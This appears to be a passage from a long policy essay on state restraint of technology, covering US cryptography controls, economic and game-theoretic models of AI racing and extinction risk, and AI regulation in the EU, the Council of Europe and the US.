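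Admiral Bobby Inman, who ran the NSA, wanted a law that would let the government review cryptography papers before publication. Universities resisted, and in February 1981 a study group under the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary system. Authors would send their papers to the NSA and could refuse any changes it requested. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that even voluntary review would restrict research. Many authors sent in their work, and the NSA requested few changes.

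The arrangement could not bind anyone who disagreed with the NSA. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast ciphers for ordinary computers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood beside Hellman in 1977. Xerox agreed, but someone who had received a copy gave it to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. By then foreign researchers were also making discoveries. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir in Israel published a powerful attack on ciphers that compares how small changes in a message alter the encrypted result. In 1994 an IBM researcher, Don Coppersmith, revealed that the company had known the method twenty years earlier and had kept quiet about it after talks with the NSA. IBM's cooperation had therefore kept the method secret for about sixteen years, longer than the NSA could manage with university researchers.

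### Clipper and the export rules

In April 1993, after the government had failed to keep strong ciphers from the public, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government decrypt them. For each call, the two phones agreed on a new 80-bit key. The chip encrypted the speech with this key and also transmitted a 128-bit block containing its serial number and an encrypted copy of the key. Two government offices each held half of the number needed to decrypt this copy. With legal authority for a wiretap, the police could read the serial number, collect both halves and listen to the call.

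In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way round the block of data that let police decrypt messages. The receiving chip checked whether a block was genuine using a 16-bit checksum, which a random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Blaze could try one about every 38 thousandths of a second, so finding a fake that the other chip would accept took about 42 minutes on average. The two users could then use the strong cipher without the police being able to decrypt their messages.

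Clipper would probably have failed even without Blaze. Criminals could buy a different product, and foreign customers had no reason to want a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt. Most of the public comments opposed the plan, few customers besides the government bought the phones, and the administration soon gave up on the chip.

Export controls lasted longest. The law treated strong ciphers as weapons, and in practice a company could easily sell a mass-market program abroad only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. American companies had to explain to foreign customers why they were getting a weaker version. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a computer testing a million a second would try them all in about 13 days. Each extra bit doubles the time, so the same computer would need more than 2,000 years for a 56-bit key, then the American standard,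 and could not search all 128-bit keys in any practical amount of time. In 1995 a researcher in France, Damien Doligez, used about 120 ordinary workstations to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key by the Netscape web browser in eight days.

In 1996 the National Research Council published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a report that Congress had requested. Thirteen of the sixteen committee members had received secret briefings, but the committee concluded that the public could debate the subject properly without the secret information. It judged that wider use of strong ciphers would do more good than harm, because they protected companies and public networks from spies and criminals, even though they also hindered the police. It advised against any law limiting ciphers inside the United States and recommended relaxing export controls gradually, starting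 with products with 56-bit keys.

The administration loosened the export rules slowly. Later in 1996 it let companies export products with 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop ways for the police to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish a cipher program, had sued the government, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the export rules restrained free speech. By then more than half the members of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill to loosen the rules.

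In January 2000 the US government let companies export mass-market encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. People could publish encryption source code on the internet if they told the government where to find it. The government kept some control over specialised products for foreign governments. In June 2026 the United States used export controls again, on AI models.

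The rules weakened security at home because many web servers went on supporting the deliberately weak keys long after anyone needed them. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using one of these keys. Vulnerable websites included those of the FBI and the NSA.

### Why germ research was easier to limit

The NSA continued its own research on ciphers but tried to limit other people's, because every strong cipher in foreign hands deprived it of intelligence that it valued highly. Nixon could limit the government's own research on germ weapons because his advisers thought the weapons were worth little to a nuclear power. The Soviet leaders also had nuclear weapons, but they drew the opposite conclusion about germ weapons.

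In 1969 most of the people who worked on germ weapons were on the government's payroll or under contract to it, and the president could redirect them with one order. Cryptographers after 1976 worked in universities and companies in many countries. They needed little more than a computer, and they wanted credit for their discoveries. Virologists fall between the two groups. They work in universities but need secure laboratories and usually federal grants, so the government could halt many of their projects by withholding money, a method that had failed with Adleman.

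Commercial demand widened the gap. Software firms lost customers abroad every year the 40-bit rule lasted, and they had supporters in Congress, whereas no company lost sales when the army destroyed its anthrax. Drug and vaccine makers do have an interest in research on dangerous germs, so the July 2026 policy leaves room for work on essential medical products.

Ease of checking does not explain why states chose to limit one field and not the other, since a vial of anthrax is as easy to hide as a program on a disk. It had more effect on whether the limits worked. Officials could monitor a large software company's exports, which may be why the rule on those exports lasted longer than the others, but they could not monitor everyone with a modem. The United States gave up its biological weapons even though there were no inspections, and the lack of inspections let the Soviet Union cheat for almost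 two decades.

Research on dangerous viruses may be moving towards the conditions that kept the NSA from controlling cryptographic research. Privately funded companies can still legally do many of the experiments that the government no longer funds, and design work on a computer doesn't require a secure laboratory.

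## Theories of when states hold back technology they need

Political scientists and economists have tried to explain why a state restrains one technology it needs and rushes ahead with another. Their theories point to different obstacles to restraint. Users may depend on the technology, investors may leave, inspections may reveal too much, rivals may press ahead, and growth may seem worth the danger. The historical cases, from Roman astrology to modern ciphers, provide a test of these theories.

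### The cases compared

| Case | Need | Fear | Limit chosen | Effect on the state's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman emperors and astrology | Forecasts for the emperor | Rivals who knew when he would die | Use: no private forecasts, repeated expulsions | Almost none |
| Ming astronomy | An accurate calendar | Rebels who read omens | Research outside the Astronomical Bureau | Errors grew until eclipse forecasts failed |
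| The papacy and Copernicus | A correct date for Easter | Loss of authority over Scripture | Publication: a moving earth only as a hypothesis | Calculation went on, but Galileo could not publish evidence |
| Soviet genetics | Bigger harvests | Western, "idealistic" science | Research | Lasting damage until the mid-1960s |
| Soviet physics | An atomic bomb | Western, "idealistic" science | None, because the conference never met | Little harm |
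| Soviet computing | Calculations for weapons | Cybernetics and leaks | Publication: forbidden words and secrecy | Late start on economic uses |
| US hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Deterrence | A weapon of genocide | Publication only | A test within three years |
| Nuclear test bans, 1963 and 1996 | Reliable weapons | Fallout and new nuclear states | Research: some tests, then all | Underground tests, then simulation, and no wholly new US warhead |
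| US germ weapons, 1969 | Very little | Public criticism and cheap weapons for poor countries | Research for attack | Defensive work continued |
| Risky virus research, 2014–2026 | Vaccines and warning of pandemics | Escape from a laboratory | Research with federal money | Delays to tuberculosis and MERS studies |
| US ciphers, 1977–2000 | Readable foreign messages and safe payments at home | Strong ciphers abroad | Publication and access | Research spread abroad, and weak keys lingered |

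The nuclear test bans suggested that governments limit weapons research only when they have a substitute, and the pattern holds more widely. The first Ming emperor restricted the study of astronomy after inheriting an excellent calendar, Stalin suppressed genetics when he had Lysenko's promises of better harvests, and Nixon gave up biological weapons when he had nuclear ones. The ruler only had to trust the substitute, and Lysenko's methods failed on Soviet farms.

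### Easy to control early, costly later

The British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change it but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains that a technology becomes entrenched in the meantime, as people and institutions adjust their behaviour to it and groups with an interest in keeping it form and obstruct control.

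American cipher policy fits half of the dilemma. In 1977 the NSA faced a handful of university researchers, and by the late 1990s it faced software companies, banks and more than half the House of Representatives. But the agency saw at once that strong ciphers would harm its work, tried to act early and still failed.

The hydrogen bomb fits this theory less well. In 1949 nobody had built one, no industry relied on it, and Truman's advisers could already describe its effects fairly accurately. If ignorance and entrenchment were the only obstacles, that would have been the ideal time to stop. The germ weapons programme was 25 years old and had just succeeded when Nixon ordered it ended. Few people outside the programme relied on it, so its age made it little harder to end.

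Limits can become entrenched too. Web servers went on supporting deliberately weak keys for fifteen years after Washington had stopped requiring them.

Entrenchment protects existing AI models more than it protects further research. A pensions ministry that has retrained its staff around today's models would fight hard to keep them, but it would lose little in the first few years if development of better ones stopped. Resistance to a limit on research would come from those who have staked money on constant improvement, such as chip makers, data-centre builders and shareholders in the laboratories.

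### Investors who punish regulators

In his 1982 article *The Market as Prison*, the American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that shareholders can restrain a government without trying to. In a market economy, private firms decide how much to invest and how many people to hire. If a new rule lowers the profits they expect, some invest less, workers lose their jobs, and voters blame the government. Officials learn to drop such rules before proposing them, even if no firm plots or lobbies against them.

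Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein tested this reasoning with a mathematical model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988). They found that a government can tax shareholders heavily without reducing investment, provided the tax is well designed and already in place.

Suppose a company has $100 of profit and can earn 10% by investing it for a year. The government takes 30% of any profit that the owners withdraw, but nothing from profit they reinvest. If the owners withdraw the money now, they keep $70. If they invest it and withdraw $110 next year, they keep $77. They still gain 10% by waiting, as they would without the tax, so they keep investing. But if the government announces the tax today and starts collecting it next year, the owners can take out $100 now or $77 later, so they take the money now. Investment falls before an expected tax takes effect and recovers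 once it is in force.

A cap on training AI models would differ from such a tax because it would forbid the investment itself. Money might move into new applications of existing models, or it might leave. The lesson about timing applies more easily. A government that spends years debating a limit could scare off investors for longer than one that quickly adopts a clear rule.

Lindblom's theory explains little about most of the historical cases. The Ming emperor and Stalin had no investors to fear, and in 1950 the American government paid for its own weapons research. Ciphers are the only case in which business clearly mattered, but software firms won by lobbying Congress and complaining about lost sales, a more ordinary kind of influence than Lindblom had in mind. The theory may explain more about AI than about any earlier case, because private companies do the research and the state is one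 customer among many.

### Inspectors who see too much

A government might accept a limit if its rivals accepted the same one, but it would need to know whether they were keeping to it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why two states rarely agree to limit their arms when they could save the money and allow enough inspectors to catch any cheating. If both arm, they end up roughly as strong relative to each other as if neither had, but much poorer.

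Coe and Vaynman argue that an agreement must let inspectors see enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting state could use what it learns to win a war.

A simplified version of their model shows how the conditions can conflict. A state would gain 50 units of whatever the two rivals bargain over if it secretly built a new weapon. Trying uses up 1 unit a year and has a 10% chance of success each year, so a year of cheating is worth 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. Keeping the agreement is worth 10, which the state loses if the weapon succeeds or if inspectors catch the state first. If inspectors catch cheating with probability *p* each year, the state loses the 10 with probability 0.1 + 0.9*p*. The agreement holds when 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*p*) is at least 4, so *p* must be at least a third. If the weapon were worth 100, a year of cheating would be worth 9, and *p* would have to be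 at least about 89%.

If inspectors who could catch more than 60% of cheating would also learn enough to make a surprise attack worthwhile, the inspected state will refuse that much access. It can sign an agreement about the first weapon, with *p* between 33% and 60%, but not about the second.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit armies and air forces because those limits would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have shown its allies and enemies the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had given up its banned weapons. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States took the obstruction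 as evidence that Iraq still had banned weapons, and invaded in 2003.

The United States and the Soviet Union found a way round the problem in 1987, when they banned land-based missiles of intermediate range. American officials first asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The final treaty allowed only limited inspections. At one Soviet factory, the Americans could use a sensor that detected whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type, without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

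*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies technologies by how easily an observer can tell their military from their civilian uses, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to go inside facilities, where they will see many other secrets if the technology is widely used. Nuclear power is hard to tell from a weapons programme, but reactors and enrichment plants stand apart from the rest of the economy, so most states let inspectors in. The problem is worst for technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widespread, which the paper places in a "dead zone".

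They divided 24 weapon technologies into 29 historical episodes because some technologies changed category over time. Five episodes fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology after 1970. Of these, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. All sixteen episodes with widespread but easily recognised technologies produced some kind of agreement, though the victors of a war imposed three of them.

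A technology can also move into or out of the dead zone. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, when Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were not, and the two superpowers could agree on limits.

The test ban talks fit both theories well. The three powers banned the tests they could detect from outside and allowed underground tests, since verifying a ban on those would have required inspections on Soviet territory.

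Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI will fall in the dead zone and that treaties to limit it will fail. They advise governments to regulate how states behave with AI, since other states can observe the effects of an action more easily than the inside of a computer. But their list leaves out technologies that only improve or support weapons, such as microprocessors, and they describe AI as an enabling technology, so the list contains nothing closely comparable to AI. They also had military AI systems in mind. A treaty limiting research could apply just to the largest training runs, which need a great many chips and do not look like ordinary office use of a chatbot. Inspectors would still have to tell a forbidden run from a permitted one without learning the company's secrets, and no state has yet accepted an AI counterpart of the 1987 sensor.

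These theories also apply only to agreements. Nixon gave up germ weapons on his own, without waiting for a treaty or inspectors.

### Rivals who will not wait

Without an agreement, each side must decide alone how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a number *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

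Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/*μ*, and each extra win adds *s* × *e* to its expected payoff. But the wins it would have had anyway, 1/*n* of the time, are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by *x*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1.

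The parameter *μ* measures how much skill matters relative to recklessness. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to one half, two teams have no reason to cut safety, but five still face a 60% risk. A larger *μ* always helps, because a team then gains less from recklessness.

More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when competitors know more about capabilities. With two bitter enemies and *μ* = 2, the risk is zero if neither knows anyone's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. In that last case, the leader can see when a rival is close behind and cuts safety to stay ahead.

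The results on information and the number of teams have exceptions. When enmity and *μ* are low, the danger can be lower if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and the strongest of many teams is rarely weak. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 6, the risk is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

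The model leaves out much of what governments can do, since its teams cannot sign an agreement, nobody regulates them, and only one can win. It still helps to explain the hydrogen bomb decision. News of the Soviet atomic test set off the American debate in 1949, as one would expect if knowing about a rival's progress makes a race fiercer. In the model's terms, Herbert York's view that the United States could safely have come second implies an *e* well below 1, while Truman acted as if *e* were close to 1.

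*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work. Firms can expect to gain from reaching AGI if the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each improve the outcome in some circumstances. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster once AGI arrives, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

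The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the race differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on even if the other stops. If the danger is large enough, each side would rather see both stop than win alone, and it races only because it expects the other to race. Two governments in that position need only a reliable way to check on each other, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need penalties, because each would want to cheat even if it trusted the other. A leader who regards the danger as a hoax will see no reason to stop in either case.

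### Growth against the risk of extinction

Even a country without rivals would have to decide how much danger to accept in return for growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, presents a simple model of this choice. In each year that society uses AI, everyone's consumption grows at a rate *g*, and humanity goes extinct with probability *d*. Society chooses only the number of years, *T*, to use AI before stopping. If humanity survives, people keep the higher level of consumption forever.

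To compare higher income with survival, the model needs a value for life. Americans behave as if a year of life were worth about $250,000, while average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly *v* = 6 years of consumption. Jones first assumes log utility, which means that every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. On that scale, a year of life is worth *v* at today's income and *v* + *gT* after *T* years of growth at rate *g*.

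The chance of surviving *T* years is e^(−*dT*), so society should choose the *T* that makes e^(−*dT*) × (*v* + *gT*) as large as possible. One more year adds *g* to the value of being alive, but it also brings a probability *d* of losing all of that value, *v* + *gT*. Society should stop when the two are equal:

*g* = *d*(*v* + *gT*), which gives *T* = 1/*d* − *v*/*g*.

If the yearly risk (*d*) is 1%, growth (*g*) is 10% and *v* is 6, then *T* = 100 − 60 = 40 years, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.4), or about 67%. Jones also calculates 40 years, with a one-in-three risk of extinction and consumption 55 times as high. Society should start only if *g*/*d* is greater than *v*. If growth is only 5%, *g*/*d* is 5 and the formula gives *T* = 100 − 120 = −20, so society should never start. Jones does not calculate that case, but he finds that the best choice is also never to use the AI when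 growth is 10% and the risk is 2%, which gives the same ratio.

Log utility assumes that people are unusually willing to gamble. Economists often assume that extra income loses value faster than log utility implies. They measure how fast with risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility. If risk aversion is 2, *v* becomes 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption compared with today. Society still stops when *v* reaches *g*/*d* = 10, but consumption is then only 57% higher than today. This takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk of extinction. If risk aversion is 3, society stops after 2.4 years, with a 2% risk.

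Longer lives would justify more extinction risk than higher consumption would. In a second model, Jones treats AI as a single gamble and asks what risk of extinction is worth taking. With risk aversion of 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% even for infinite consumption. If the AI also halved the death rate, society should accept up to 29%.

Jones says he made up the yearly risks for illustration, and the answer depends strongly on them. Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% cuts the best choice from 40 years of using AI to none. The model also leaves out safety spending, which Jones studied in a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He found that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the danger was justified in most of the scenarios he tried, even if nobody cared about future generations.

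Poorer countries should be more willing to accept the risk, because a person with little to spend gains more from growth. With log utility, someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American has a *v* of about 3.7. At 5% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the formula implies that this person's country should run AI for 26 years, while the United States should not start.

Under the formula, the race argument holds only if domestic AI would protect against a rival's AI, or if both programmes would lead to the same disaster, so that stopping at home would add little safety. Suppose instead that the rival will use AI for a fixed number of years whatever happens, and that its AI adds a separate risk of extinction. This lowers everyone's chance of survival by the same factor for every choice of *T* at home, so the best *T* does not change.

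In Jones's model, society can only use the AI or stop, but a government that paces research could spend the extra time making AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and the delay short enough that a rival cannot overtake. Gan takes the numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimates a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely.

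Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. A laboratory working at full speed then needs 18 months to build AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that people lose control of AI along the way. The final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times. If the laboratory used all its chips for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The regulator can allow 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the danger ceiling and the 30-month limit.

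One policy that can keep them is to put every chip into safety first and then follow the original development schedule. This works because the laboratory's supply of chips quadruples each year. A laboratory that starts a year late can follow the same schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. Even at the lowest productivity for which this policy works, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8%.

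Over five years, customers lose 13% of the value of the laboratory's services, but they lose all of it for the first two years. A government that ran its offices on the company's models could hardly accept that, even if it cared little about getting better ones. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the first phase can be as short as 7.5 months and the five-year loss falls to 4.1%. Nobody has measured that productivity, so a regulator would have to make its promise without knowing which case applied.

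No ruler in the historical cases made a calculation of this kind. The dispute over dangerous flu viruses comes closest, because scientists published estimates of the yearly risk. They have had much more trouble estimating the benefit, and Jones's rule requires both estimates.

### Technologies that states left alone

Most of these theories explain why restraint is rare, but Matthijs Maas, a scholar of technology law, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that restraint is more common than people think. His examples include weapons that spread radioactive dust, nuclear-powered aircraft, weather control during the Vietnam War, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The Soviet Union abandoned an early computer network, and Japan's shoguns restricted firearms for 250 years. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes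 that states started or considered, most of which they gave up.

Some of these cases had causes other than caution. England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them, and early electric cars lost out partly because buyers thought petrol cars more manly. Maas accepts that cost, bureaucratic quarrels or doubts about whether the technology would work explain many of his cases. He finds only a few in which treaties, public pressure or concern about risk were decisive.

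AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* uses a stricter test. It collects cases in which people gave up a large benefit because of harm that would not soon fall on the decision-makers themselves. The group has investigated three:

- Geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back the experiments.
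- Some countries gave up nuclear power worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and with it 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Trials that deliberately infect volunteers could have speeded up vaccines for COVID-19, at a gain of $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives, but ethics boards get more blame for harming a volunteer than for delaying a cure.

A longer list, which includes human genetic engineering and nanotechnology, awaits investigation.

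These cases show that a technology can be held back despite large financial incentives to develop it, but they are weaker evidence about states that already depend on one. No country was using geoengineering when it held back, and the patients whom faster vaccines would have saved could not have known who they were. Nuclear power is the best comparison, because Germany decided to close power stations that were running, but even Germany could buy electricity from other sources instead.

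Counts of such cases can err in both directions. They can be too low because weapons that were never built leave fewer records than weapons that were used, and because, as Maas adds, people tend to assume that an abandoned project could never have worked. They can be too high if researchers include projects that were merely useless. No general needed Teller's bomb, so the decision not to build it doesn't show restraint.

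A fair estimate of how often states hold back would count every technology that a state seriously considered, even those it went on to build. Nuclear weapons come closest to allowing this. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and ten states, about a quarter to a third of that number, are known to have built the weapons, though American and Soviet pressure stopped some of the others. Vaynman and Volpe also tried to avoid picking convenient cases by including every type of weapon that states have armed themselves with. But this excludes the types that states abandoned, so their study cannot show how often states hold back before a weapon exists.

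Maas does not expect states to find AI easy to hold back. Technologies that states gave up voluntarily often needed many years of work before they earned anything, belonged to a single institution, or repelled the public. The germ weapons program that Nixon ended in 1969 had all three features. AI companies earn money from each model while developing the next, and several of them compete, so a single order cannot end the work as Nixon's did.

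Public aversion may have grown since Maas wrote. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Maas suggests that lawyers who want restraint should look beyond treaties, for example by redirecting investment in computer hardware or changing which government departments gain from a technology.

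## AI rules and their exemptions for research and defence, 2017 to 2025

In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, which used AI to find objects in drone video. Three months later China's government announced that the country would lead the world in AI by 2030. Over the next eight years governments wrote their first general rules for AI while becoming its customers. Nearly all of these rules govern what people may sell or how they may use a finished system, and most exempt the armed forces and laboratory research.

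### What the European AI Act leaves out

The AI Act (European Union, 2024), which took effect in stages from August 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by use. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and attaches duties to "high-risk" ones, such as deciding who gets a welfare benefit. Article 2 exempts defence and most research.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor. The recitals, which explain the Act's clauses (reproduced in *Article 2 Scope*, part of the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide), give two main reasons: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is better suited to regulating the use of lethal force.

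The word "exclusively" matters more to sellers than to armies. A company that sells one face-recognition system to both soldiers and police must comply with the Act. But a defence ministry can adopt any commercial model without the Act restricting how it uses it, so an army could buy a civilian system and use it to choose targets. According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, negotiators settled the clause in the final stage of the talks, and national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to separate in practice from public security, which it covers.

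The EU's AI Act exempts research in two clauses. The first covers any AI system or model built and used only for scientific research and development. The second covers research, testing and development on AI systems "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", except for tests in real-world conditions. It applies to companies as well as universities. The recitals justify both clauses by the need to support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

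The Act does reach companies that put general-purpose models on the European market. They must document how they trained and tested a model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and treats it as a systemic risk unless the company can show otherwise. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It must also try to provoke the model into dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025. *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), from KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, gives August 2026 as the start date for fines for breaking them.

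One of these duties requires companies to assess risks that come from "the development" of a systemic-risk model as well as from its sale. A voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to sign, fills in the details. Its signatories promise to continue development only if they themselves judge the risks acceptable. This is the closest EU law comes to limiting AI research.

### Does automated AI research count as research?

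Before selling a new model, a company might use it to write code for the model's successor. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines whether the Act covers this use. The Act doesn't mention it, so the answer depends on how courts would read several clauses together.

Pistillo thinks the EU AI Act mostly covers models that a company uses internally before release. Under the Act, a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system "for own use in the Union", so the exemption for work before release ends once its staff start using the model. The exemption for science does not apply either, because it covers only systems built solely for science, and a general-purpose model has many other uses. Pistillo compares this with EU chemicals law, which is more lenient towards experiments that use less than a tonne of a substance a year than towards trials in a full-scale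 factory. By that standard, a model that runs much of a company's research looks more like the factory trial.

There are good arguments against this reading. Under one recital, the duties attached to a model do not apply when a company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect anyone's rights. A laboratory whose researchers all work in San Francisco could also argue that it is not using the model in the Union. Pistillo points to a clause covering foreign systems whose output is used in the Union, but it is unclear whether better code for a future model would count as output.

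*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the EU AI Act's duties apply in many more cases than AI researchers realise, and that ordinary ways of publishing research can trigger them. If so, the Act could be less likely to cover a company that uses its strongest model only internally than a university scientist who posts a small model online.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

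The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day. The treaty requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The exclusions in the Council of Europe (2024) convention are broader than the EU's. The convention excludes matters "relating to national defence". States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although they must still respect international law and their own democratic institutions. It does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. Each state also decides whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies or to deal with those companies through "other appropriate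 measures".

The treaty excludes defence because the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 keeps defence out of the Council's work, as the European Commission (2025) pointed out when it proposed that the EU join the treaty. The negotiators chose to exclude research as well, though no such rule required it.

### The American duty to report large training runs

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 applied more directly to AI research than either European text. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies. The order directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report "any ongoing or planned activities" to train powerful dual-use models, who held the finished models, how those models were protected and what safety tests had shown (Federal Register, 2023).

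The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that theoretical speed, a cluster would reach the main threshold in about 11.6 days (10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds) and the biological one in about 17 minutes. Officials could therefore learn of a dangerous training run from a company's reported plans, and could learn where the machines were even if no company had reported a plan.

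The 2023 US executive order on AI required companies to report certain AI training to the government but did not limit what they could train. It also promoted the government's own use of AI, telling the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security to test whether language models could find flaws in government software. Its guidelines for testing AI did not cover AI used in national security systems.

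Many people expected stricter rules to follow. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that frontier regulation was already government policy in the United States, China, the EU and Britain. He suggested that the next steps could be a risk assessment before each frontier training run and, in time, approval from a regulator, as for rocket launches and some biological experiments. Such requirements would have been a real limit on research. That year the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

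### Chip controls as a limit on a rival's research

The US government had already tried to slow AI research in China. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and parts for supercomputers. It also restricted Americans from helping certain Chinese factories make chips. In the rule, published in the Federal Register (2022), the bureau accused China of using such systems to improve its military planning, autonomous weapons and radar jamming.

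These rules restrict access to chips, and in effect they limit a rival's research. American companies faced no equivalent rule and could buy as many chips as they could afford. The US government had treated ciphers similarly, continuing its own research while trying to restrict everyone else's. In December 2025 President Trump loosened the controls by agreeing to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a much stronger chip than it had been selling there, if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds.

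### The turn of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. This ended the only federal duty on AI companies to report their training runs, in about the year when the largest models probably first passed 10²⁶ operations. Its nearest replacement is the voluntary scheme of June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the scheme asks companies to let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners, mainly to test its hacking ability. Officials may see a finished model if its maker agrees, whereas under Biden's order they would have heard about the training in advance. The Service warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

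In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and free speech from its work to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. No law changed, because the institute had never had the power to make a company submit a model. That June the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

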